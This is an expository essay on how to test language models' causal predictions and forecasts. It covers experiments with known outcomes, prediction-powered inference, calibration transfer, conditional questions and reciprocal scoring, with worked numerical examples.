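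Researchers can also use the autoencoder for a more direct experiment, strengthening a feature while leaving the request unchanged. In the 2008 case described earlier, the model wrongly predicted a rise in the Treasury bill rate because it didn't account for the central bank's rate cuts. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing (a central bank's large-scale purchase of bonds), the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response. This shows that strengthening the feature can change both the forecast and the stated reason. It doesn't prove that the feature's weakness caused the original mistake, because strengthening a different feature might also have lowered the forecast. The researchers also knew the correct answer when they chose which feature to strengthen.

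These measurements are also uncertain. The researchers labeled the features using texts written by another language model, so a label may be too broad or wrong. The output's sensitivity is measured for small changes around the model's current state, and may not accurately predict the effect of removing a concept completely. The measurements also require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have for Gemma 2 but not for GPT-5. To study GPT-5's April 8 revision, they can only vary the documents and see how the forecast changes.

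## Checking predicted effects against experiments

A historical decomposition relies on assumptions about how the economy works to estimate what April's inflation would have been without the rise in energy prices. A randomized experiment instead uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the treatment.

Suppose researchers want to know whether weekly text messages listing vacancies help unemployed people find work. They enrol 2,000 job seekers and pick 1,000 at random to receive the messages. After three months, 42% of the recipients have a job, compared with 38% of the others. Because the researchers picked the recipients at random, the two groups would probably have done about equally well without the messages, so 38% is a fair estimate of the share of recipients who would have had a job without them.

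In Holland's notation, the average treatment effect is

E[*Y*ₜ − *Y*𝒸] = E[*Y*ₜ] − E[*Y*𝒸]

where E means the average over all the people in the study. The left side averages differences that nobody can observe for any one person. The right side needs only one average for each condition, and each group provides an estimate of one of them. The estimated effect here is 4 percentage points. Monthly US inflation has no second group, and comparing April with March does not provide one, because much more than energy prices may have changed.

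A tester can describe a planned experiment to a language model, ask it to predict the effect before it has any access to the result, and compare the prediction with the experiment's estimate. Repeating this over many experiments gives a track record for the model's causal predictions. The record covers the average effects of treatments that someone chose to apply, so it does not directly test explanations of why one person found a job or why inflation rose in one month.

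### Signs, order and size

The share of predictions with the correct sign is the simplest measure. It needs a benchmark, because researchers mostly test treatments they expect to help. If 80% of the estimated effects are positive, a model that always predicts a positive effect is right 80% of the time.

The correlation between predicted and measured effects shows how closely the two follow a straight line, but not whether the predictions are the right size. Suppose a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points in three experiments, and the measured effects are 1, 2 and 3. All the signs are correct and the correlation is 1, but every prediction is twice the measured effect. Regressing measured effects on predicted effects, as in the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, gives a slope of 0.5, which shows that the predictions would have to be halved to match the measurements.

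Without this correction, the predictions are no more accurate than always answering zero, because both miss by 1, 2 and 3 points. By the earlier condition for beating a benchmark, the predictions do better than zero only if the slope of a line through the origin exceeds 0.5.

The correlation can also change with the wording of the outcomes. For example, results of 2, 3 and 4 and predictions of 3, 4 and 2 correlate at −0.5. If the second experiment had measured distrust instead of trust, its result and prediction would become −3 and −4, and the correlation would rise to about 0.92, even though the model's errors would be the same size. A tester should therefore fix the direction of each outcome in advance and also report the squared error, which does not depend on that direction.

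### Noise in the experiments

The 4-point effect in the job example is uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/1,000 + 0.38 × 0.62/1,000), or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. A model that predicted 2 points could therefore be closer to the true effect than one that predicted 4.

This noise limits the correlation that any forecaster can reach. Let *τ* be the true effect, and assume that the experiments have similar standard errors, SE. Then

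correlation with estimates = correlation with true effects × √(Var(*τ*) / (Var(*τ*) + SE²))

If true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points across experiments and each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the estimates at only about 0.88.

The limit on the correlation is much lower for interactions, which are differences between effects, such as the effect on women minus the effect on men. With two equally large subgroups, an interaction has twice the standard error of the overall effect, here 4.4 points. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, perfect predictions would correlate with the estimates at about 0.41. A low correlation for interactions can therefore reflect sampling error in the experiments as well as errors in the model's predictions.

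Noise in the experimental results does not change the slope on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel at every level of the prediction. Random variation in the model's answers lowers the slope, so averaging several runs helps.

### Survey experiments and a twofold overstatement

In a survey experiment, people read different texts, assigned at random, and then answer the same questions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 such experiments with nationally representative US samples, totaling 476 effects and 105,165 participants. For each text, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the questions as a range of fictional Americans. They took the difference between the average simulated answers as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, which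 equaled or exceeded that of human forecasts.

Some of the experiments could have been in GPT-4's training data, but *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation between predicted and observed effects was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been. It also notes that correlations were low for field experiments and for interactions with characteristics such as gender and ethnicity.

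The journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers the same number of experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues confirm that correlations stayed high for studies not published or posted by GPT-4's cutoff. They also added 15 megastudies (large studies that each compare many treatments) with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower for these, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

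GPT-4 systematically overstated effect sizes, by a factor of about two according to the German newspaper taz (*KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*), which reports the same pattern in human forecasts. If that corresponds to a slope of about 0.5 when measured effects are regressed on predicted ones, the uncorrected predictions were roughly as accurate as predicting zero every time, despite the high correlation. They would still be useful for choosing which of ten messages to test first. But someone deciding whether a programme's effect would justify its cost should first shrink the prediction, using a slope fitted to other experiments of the same kind.

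Model and human forecasts can look equally good by chance in a single study. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, close to the 0.87 for 119 experts and far above the 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

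Language models often predict interactions less well than main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Part of this difference may arise because the original experiments, which were the basis for comparison, measured interactions with more noise than main effects.

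### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

When a model simulates participants, the resemblance between its answers and real ones can be a misleading measure of how well it predicts a treatment's effect. Suppose that 50% of the comparison group and 55% of the treated group support a policy in a real experiment. A simulation that gives 51% and 51% is close to the real answers but predicts no effect. Another that gives 30% and 35% is 20 points too low in both groups, but it predicts the correct 5-point effect because the errors cancel.

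In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, Li and Ji (2026) found only a weak correlation between how well simulated answers reproduced the properties of human answers and how accurate the estimated treatment effects were. Choosing the models, prompts and target populations with the most realistic answers could make the estimated effects less accurate. They found the same pattern in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries and 20,785 participants. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred effects on behaviour from patterns in attitudes.

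In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on human responses from 210 experiments to improve simulated results. If Li and Ji are right, a model that gives more realistic answers doesn't necessarily predict effects better, so a tester has to measure both.

### Field experiments and results released after training

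Field experiments take place in ordinary settings such as schools, shops and workplaces, and often measure what people do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments in the economics literature, with 78% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments were already published, the 78% may partly reflect recall of their findings.

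Economists often register an experiment before its results exist. The registration describes the treatment, participants and outcomes, and a more detailed pre-analysis plan sets out the calculations. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used these documents to test six models on papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans without seeing the papers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. One question was how much certain pricing schemes would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The forecasting models had no web access.

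Of 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers passed all the checks. Most of the others did not match a result in the paper, or Vivalt could not convert the result to a common scale by dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. In the job example, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 38% chance is √(0.38 × 0.62) ≈ 0.49, so an effect of 4 percentage points is about 0.08 standard deviations.

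The table shows the mean squared errors for papers released from May 2026 onwards, after every model's cutoff. Each paper has equal weight. The last two columns cover the results with known standard errors. Vivalt removes the experiments' own noise by subtracting each squared standard error from the squared forecast error, which on average leaves the squared distance between the forecast and the true effect.

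| Forecaster | All 862 effects | 538 effects with standard errors | Same effects, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0239 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0336 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 62% lower with the noise removed. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.6 percentage points for an outcome like finding a job. That error is small, but many of the effects were small too. Predicting each paper's effects from the average in the other papers gave a median absolute error of 0.082 standard deviations.

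A policymaker might predict an effect by averaging past studies of the same treatment and outcome, which is a harder benchmark to beat. Vivalt used an older collection of development research to calculate how well such averages predicted the result of a study left out of the average. After she rescaled the older effects to match the size of the newer ones, the averages had a mean squared error of 0.0352, compared with Astra's 0.0213. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), and the two sets of studies cover different treatments.

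The models also predicted the size of effects better than GPT-4 had on survey experiments. Lines fitted to forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and Astra and 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5, so the predictions needed much less shrinking. However, the slopes may depend heavily on three of the 21 papers, because every effect has equal weight and those papers supplied 611 of the 862 effects. The plans for the three papers also described findings from pilot studies, which the forecasters could read. One plan, for an audit of nursing-home admissions, reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. Without the three papers, Astra's mean squared error rose from 0.021 to 0.023, and the error from always predicting zero rose from 0.040 to 0.044, so the accuracy does not depend on the pilot findings.

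Vivalt also asked the models for 80% ranges. For five of the six models, these contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, and GPT-5.1's contained 65.3%. Other testers found much worse coverage for ranges on news events and population statistics. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the widths helped to identify effects that were hard to predict. The variation between repeated answers was again a poor guide to uncertainty. Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations between two identical requests, while its average error was 0.098.

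Researchers often present results before releasing a paper, so its release date does not rule out leakage. Vivalt therefore excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in seminar abstracts, slides or news reports. The models' answers indicated recall of results from some of the excluded papers but none of the remaining ones. This check can miss leakage, so Vivalt also removed the papers whose results the models predicted most accurately, up to about half of the sample. The models' predictions were still more accurate than using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction.

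The tested results may also be unrepresentative. Vivalt favoured plans with detailed descriptions, whose experiments may be among the most predictable, and could score only outcomes that the papers reported. There is also little evidence about natural experiments, in which researchers compare groups that a policy happened to treat differently. Two of the 39 papers Vivalt considered were natural experiments, one on school phone bans and the other on limits to buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Both compared changes over time in places with and without the policy. This method gives unbiased estimates only if the outcome would have changed equally in both groups of places without the policy, so a gap between a model's prediction and the estimate is harder to interpret than in a randomized trial.

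### Published estimates as the answer key

Researchers also test whether models can predict published findings. *EconCausal* (2025) gives a model a description of the setting, a treatment and an outcome, and has it choose one of four labels: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or an effect that varies between groups or methods. The correct labels come from empirical studies in leading economics and finance journals. A second task tests whether the model can take account of the setting, by adding examples of the same or a comparable relationship in other settings, where the effect may have a different sign.

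The labels depend partly on how large a study was. An estimated effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.8 counts as an increase, but with a standard error of 1.2 it counts as no significant effect. A model that correctly predicts a small positive effect would be marked wrong in the second case. To get the label right, it would have to predict the study's precision as well as the effect.

A model can correctly predict an experiment's result by having memorized it, by having learned the usual result for that kind of treatment, or by inferring it from the description. Relying on the usual result is legitimate, and human experts do it too. But a literature can be wrong in a consistent direction, for example if journals prefer results that confirm a popular theory. A model that has learned that literature would then match the published estimates but be wrong about the treatment's effect, and only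 new outcomes could reveal the error.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) extends the EconCausal test to ideologically contested relationships. A model whose predictions matched one side's expectations might do well on the findings that support that side and badly on the rest, so a tester should report accuracy for each group of findings separately.

The published numbers can also contain mistakes. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the data and code behind articles in five economics journals. For 3,460 of the 4,452 sets of files, the model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix. A discrepancy may be trivial, so this does not mean that 78% of the findings are wrong, but it is still a good reason to check the estimates in an answer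 key, especially where several strong models disagree with the published sign.

### Interest rates, taxes and public spending

Because central banks do not run randomized experiments with interest rates, economists look for policy changes that were not a response to the state of the economy, then measure what followed.

In 2004, Christina and David Romer took the Federal Reserve's intended interest-rate changes and removed the part that its own forecasts could explain. They treated the remainder as a series of monetary policy shocks. High-frequency identification instead measures how far a Federal Reserve decision surprised traders by how much their expectations of interest rates jump within minutes of the announcement. Economists then estimate how GDP and prices changed after such surprises.

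Historical records provide shocks for taxes and spending. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026) gives examples based on tax laws that economists classified by motive and on news about military spending. For monetary policy, it uses surprises from a 2015 study by Gertler and Karadi, in which a typical shock raised the one-year interest rate by about 0.06 percentage points. To compare the estimated effect with a model's prediction for a rise of 0.25 points, the tester has to multiply both the estimate and its standard error by about four. This scaling assumes that larger shocks have proportionally larger effects.

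Estimates of this kind usually come with wide ranges. *Large SVARs* (2025) estimates that real GDP and prices fall persistently after monetary policy tightens, and that higher government spending raises GDP for about two quarters. The published ranges are 68% bands, so under the model used, the true response at any given date has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside them. A 95% band would be about twice as wide if the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped. The shocks are also uncertain, and *General Seemingly Unrelated Local Projections* (2024) estimates ranges for both the Romers' shocks and the shocks' effects on GDP.

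Suppose the estimated effect of a rate rise on GDP is −0.3%, with a 68% band from −0.6% to 0%. Predictions of −0.1% and −0.5% both fall inside the band, so the test can't separate them. A prediction of +1% would clearly fail. Such estimates are therefore more useful for rejecting implausible predictions than for ranking plausible ones.

Human forecasts are a useful comparison for those of language models. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,500 US households and 1,500 experts about shocks to oil supply, interest rates, government spending and income taxes. Respondents received the same facts about the economy and forecast unemployment and inflation with and without the shock. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect each person expected. These expected effects varied widely, even on whether a shock would raise or lower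 unemployment or inflation.

The disagreement is sharpest for interest rates and inflation. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that most households expect a rate rise to increase inflation, while most experts expect the opposite. Households tend to think firms will pass on higher borrowing costs, and experts think demand will weaken. A language model's training text includes both accounts, so its answer may depend on whether the prompt is worded like a household's question or an economist's.

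A tester could give language models the same scenarios and compare their answers with those of both groups and with the estimated responses. In an earlier version of the study, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the experts' average predictions were close to those of standard economic models and to estimates from historical data. But the experts had studied those economic models and estimates, and a language model was probably trained on text about them, so a match would not be independent evidence that the experts are right.

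Some predicted effects of monetary policy can be checked against new policy surprises. Before a Federal Reserve announcement, a tester could ask a model how share prices and exchange rates would respond to an interest-rate rise 0.25 percentage points larger than traders expect. After many announcements, the tester could check whether the predicted reactions had the right sign and size. Testing predictions about GDP and inflation would require decades of announcements, because those effects take months to appear and other shocks move both indicators in the meantime.

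## Judgements whose outcome is never observed

A tester can use new policy surprises to check some predicted effects, but the analyst still has no outcome for the claim about energy. If the model's last fifty inflation nowcasts were accurate and its ranges well calibrated, the analyst may conclude that the model should be believed about energy too. People reason the same way when they trust a good forecaster's view of the year 2100, or of whether a recession would have happened without a tax cut.

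The argument needs three premises. The unanswerable question has to resemble those in the record in subject and in the skill it requires. The same model has to answer both kinds of question, with the same request and tools. The model's errors must not depend on whether anyone can check the answer.

A language model's errors may differ between questions whose outcomes are observed and questions nobody can check. Agencies measure inflation, so the training text contains many inflation figures and accounts of failed forecasts. But a mistaken explanation of inflation can circulate for decades because no data release contradicts it. Developers can also use resolved questions to train a model to forecast better, but they have no answers to train on for questions that never resolve.

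Resemblance is difficult to judge because language models often fail where people would not. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, cite an earlier model that could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31. In another of their examples, which is closer to the problem of causal claims, researchers trained a model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It predicted the next turn with high accuracy, but the street map they reconstructed from it looked nothing like Manhattan. Newer models may do the calculation correctly, but the taxi example still shows that a model can predict well without an accurate representation of the underlying structure.

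### Correcting a total from a random check

The argument is much stronger when a tester can check a random sample of the cases. Suppose a model reads 1,000 reports of company visits and concludes that 62% of the firms raised their prices. The tester draws another 100 reports at random from the same source and matches them to records of what the firms charged.

| | Records show a rise | Records show no rise | Total |
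|---|---|---|---|
| Model says the firm raised prices | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Model says it did not | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model put the share at 60% in this sample, 10 points too high. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract the average error in the checked cases from the model's figure for the unchecked ones, which gives 62 − 10 = 52%. With *n* checked and *N* unchecked cases, the 95% interval extends on either side by

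1.96 × √(*σ*²(error)/*n* + *σ*²(answer)/*N*)

The error is +1 for a false "raised", −1 for a false "did not" and 0 for a correct answer, so the variance of the errors is 0.26 − 0.10² = 0.25. The variance of the model's answers is 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24. The 95% margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.24/1,000) ≈ 0.10, and the interval runs from about 42% to 62%. Treating all 1,000 answers as correct would have given an estimate of 62% with a margin of only 3 points.

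This correction requires knowing how often the model makes each kind of error, not just how often it is right. The model was right in 74 of the 100 cases. If it had made 13 errors of each kind, its accuracy would have been the same, but its total would have needed no correction.

The 100 records alone give an estimate of 50% with a margin of 9.8 points, slightly smaller than the 10.3 points of the corrected estimate. In this example, the model's 1,000 answers made the result less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adapting the method to the quality of the predictions. The tester starts from the records and adds only a share *λ* of the difference between the model's two figures:

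estimate = 50% + *λ*(62% − 60%)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the earlier 52%, and if *λ* is 0 the estimate does not use the model. The best value is the covariance of answers and records divided by the product of the answers' variance and (1 + *n*/*N*). Here it is 0.12 / (0.24 × 1.1) ≈ 0.45, which gives an estimate of 50.9% with a margin of about 8.7 points.

People need to check fewer cases when the model is more accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on photographs of galaxies. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed people to label 189 images when they also used a model's predictions, and 449 when they did not.

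Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained readers had sorted by policy area. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the readers' labels for only 250, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts such as its sponsor's party. Estimates based on the language models' labels alone were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. They were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 reader-labelled bills alone.

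Without a checked sample, the results depended on choices that seem unimportant. Five OpenAI models labeled financial headlines as good or bad news in response to nine versions of the request. Changing only the model or the wording changed the size of the estimated relationship between the labels and share returns, and sometimes its sign.

Checking a random sample lets the tester correct the total, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked answers are wrong. In the example, 18 of the model's 60 "raised" answers in the sample were wrong, so an unchecked "raised" has about a 70% chance of being right.

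### When the checkable cases are different

The correction can make an estimate worse if the checked cases are not a random sample. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 firms are retailers and 600 provide services, and the model estimates that 62% of each group raised prices. Price records exist only for the retailers and show that 52% of them did. The true share among service firms is 72%, which the model underestimates because their reports describe price rises in terms it misses. The overall share is then 0.4 × 52 + 0.6 × 72 = 64%. Applying the retailers' 10-point correction to all firms lowers the estimate from 62% to 52%, which is further from the true share.

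The uncorrected figure of 62% is only 2 points too low. A tester who checks 100 retailers and subtracts 10 points gets 52%, with an interval of 42% to 62% that excludes the true figure. Checking more retailers would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to adjust for some known differences between checked and unchecked cases. If the records covered a few service firms, the tester could weight those firms more heavily so that services made up 60% of the correction. The adjustment assumes that the model makes the same errors on service firms with and without records. The researchers also counted plankton in images from 2014 using a correction from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. They had to assume that the model confused plankton with other matter at the same rates in both years.

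These adjustments can't help if the tester has no records for any service firm. Without assumptions about those firms, the tester can conclude from the retailers' records only that the overall share is between 21%, if no service firm raised prices, and 81%, if all of them did.

As with the service firms, the claim about energy can't be checked against an observed outcome, because a tester has no record of the true causes for any real month. Simulated economies and experiments can provide effects to check such claims against, but not for a random sample of real months.

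For some judgements, it is unclear what a check would measure. Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers to ask whether they can describe a procedure whose answer they would trust, however expensive. Whether energy was an "important" cause, for example, has no single answer until the person making the claim specifies the alternative and the rule for dividing the total among causes. Researchers could avoid this work by defining importance as a particular model's output, but the answer would then change with the model or the wording of the request.

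### Whether accuracy carries over

People's forecasts provide some evidence on how far a track record on resolved questions applies to unresolved ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Some of the 172 questions had short deadlines, and others asked about risks up to 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasters' long-run forecasts with their accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

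Nobody knows the outcomes for 2100, so this result can't show whether the more accurate forecasters are also better at judging distant risks. Neither side of the disagreement has been clearly more accurate so far, but this finding is tentative because 38 questions may be too few to identify the better forecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that separating skill from luck takes around 100 different questions.

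On the short-run questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of these questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can build a good record on such questions by expecting little to change, but that record is weak evidence of how well they would judge a sudden break.

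The direction of the errors also differed by topic. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI systems later made on four benchmarks, and the experts gave it 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Using the AI questions to fit a correction for excessive caution about technology would have made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

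For language models, researchers have tested whether calibration on one set of questions carries over to another:

- *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a correction on one collection of general-knowledge questions and found only a marginal loss on two others.
- *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on two unfamiliar question sets compared with the best method that uses a single confidence statement, but the paper still describes calibration outside the training material as challenging.
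- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted corrections on three question sets and tried each on all three. On average, one of its error measures fell in every combination. For a set of exam questions, corrections from the other two sets even worked better than one fitted to the exam questions themselves.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate companion system to judge how likely a model's answers are to be right, and also tests it on versions of the model from other stages of training. Calibration error stayed between 0.09 and 0.12. The results were less consistent for models that had learned to reason about their own confidence, perhaps because this training had changed their internal workings more. The premise that the same model answers both kinds of question can therefore be relaxed, but only for small changes to the model.

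These results are encouraging, but every question had a known answer, which the researchers needed to measure calibration. Most of the questions were also about established facts, and answering those is a different task from judging what would have happened. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialized subjects and that a model's stated confidence may be a learned way of speaking, but it does not measure either possibility.

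A tester can measure how quickly a forecasting record becomes less informative as questions differ more from the ones it covers. One way is to fit a correction to every subject but one, then score it on the subject left out. Another is to compare forecast errors at one month, one year and five years. If a correction fitted on subjects such as employment fails on inflation, or errors grow quickly with the horizon, the tester has good reason to give little weight to judgements whose outcome is never observed. If corrections work across subjects and errors grow slowly, there is more reason to trust those judgements, but this still assumes that the unobserved cases are like the observed ones.

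### Early indicators chosen in advance

Observable events may provide evidence about a question that can't be settled directly. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a country will default on its debt by 2050. It also gives a 60% chance that interest payments will exceed a certain share of tax revenue by 2030 if the country is going to default by 2050, and a 20% chance if it isn't. These forecasts imply a 28% chance that payments will cross the threshold (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2). By Bayes' rule, the chance of default should rise to 43% if they cross it (0.12/0.28) and fall to 11% if they don't (0.08/0.72).

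The tester has to record the indicator and both conditional probabilities in advance. Otherwise, someone can easily find a statistic in 2030 that appears to confirm the original view.

An analyst can also use this method to test explanations. If energy drove the rise in inflation, prices should have risen more for goods that take a lot of energy to produce and transport, and inflation should ease after energy prices fall. The analyst can write down both predictions before looking at the detailed figures. The explanation loses support if the predictions fail, and if they succeed, it gains support only to the extent that rival explanations made those results unlikely.

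The main weakness is that the outcome in 2030 tests the 28% but not the 60% and 20% that connect it to 2050. A model could forecast interest payments perfectly and still be wrong about what they mean for default. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest testing how well people predict one another's judgements of which questions are informative, which replaces the missing outcome with other people's opinions. They also acknowledge that the gains in information may extend only one to five years ahead.

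### Chains of conditional questions

A tester can also split a distant event into steps and ask for the probability of each step if the earlier ones happen:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*)

For example, a model might give a party a 40% chance of winning power, a 50% chance of then calling a referendum on leaving a currency union, and a 50% chance of winning that vote. Together these imply a 10% chance of leaving by this route. The tester can score the first forecast after the election, the second only if the party wins power, and the third only if it then calls the referendum.

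Small errors multiply along the chain. If each of the three probabilities is 1.2 times too high, the product is 1.73 times too high, so the true chance is about 5.8%. The chain also omits other routes, such as a government that leaves without a referendum. The last steps are usually the least familiar, and they are also the least likely to be scored.

People can also mistake conditional forecasts for causal claims. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when the epidemic is severe, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate while believing that it saves lives. The invented figures below assume that severe and mild waves are equally likely.

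| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 400,000 | 80,000 |

The mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in both cases. But if a mandate comes, the wave has an 80% chance of being severe, so expected deaths are 0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 80,000 = 336,000. If no mandate comes, the chance is 20%, so expected deaths are 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000. Both forecasts are correct and would score well, but subtracting one from the other suggests that mandates cause 156,000 deaths. The same mistake is possible with interest rates, because central banks tend to raise them when they expect high inflation.

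Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That question is about the policy's effect, but no observed outcome can settle it.

### Scoring judges against one another

If no outcome will ever be observed, a tester can score each forecast against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the tester divides forecasters with good records into two independent groups and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the others to work hard and answer honestly do best by looking for the right answer themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares the right answer to a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

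Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about outcomes due at the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, share prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. The scores below are medians, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

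| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People were about as accurate when they tried to match the panel as when they tried to match the outcome, though slightly less accurate when the score covered all five percentiles (*p* = 0.03). But the panel was the most accurate group, and its members had earned their reputation on similar short-term questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the panel were wrong.

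In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how 13 policies would change US deaths from COVID-19, and the teams' answers converged. Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight. This later assessment is more informative than the convergence, because the scoring directly rewarded the teams for converging.

The main weakness of rewarding forecasters for agreeing is that they can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 500 million after careful modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero without any work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one person will do the careful modelling, and expects careful modelling to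 lead to the same answer, only that answer remains stable.

The method also rewards forecasters for copying an error that they expect from others. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a forecaster gives weight *α* to being right and *π* to matching the group, so the best forecast is

*f* = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected group forecast) / (*α* + *π*)

With *α* = 1 and *π* = 3, someone who believes that energy added 2 points to inflation but expects the group to say 4 should answer 3.5. They should also ignore evidence that the others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

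This reply assumes that the 50 people search independently, but language models often share errors and sources. Two copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly without knowing anything about energy prices. A tester who uses reciprocal scoring with models should at least choose models that make different mistakes on questions with known outcomes.

Other forms of peer prediction try to reward honesty instead of conformity. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted, so a minority view can score well. The theory relies on assumptions about how people's beliefs are related, and even when the method works, it encourages people to report what they believe, which may be wrong.

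### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that people act on can change the outcome used to score it. Suppose a central bank responds to every inflation forecast and always brings inflation back to 2%. Inflation would then be 2% whether the forecast was 1% or 5%. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope would be zero, as if the forecasts were worthless, even if each one had correctly predicted what would have happened without the bank's response.

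The objection does not apply to nowcasts of consumer prices for a month that is already over, because no forecast can change what shoppers paid. For later months, a tester can keep the forecasts secret until the outcome is known. But this only tests the model when its forecasts are secret, and policymakers have to see the forecasts to use them.

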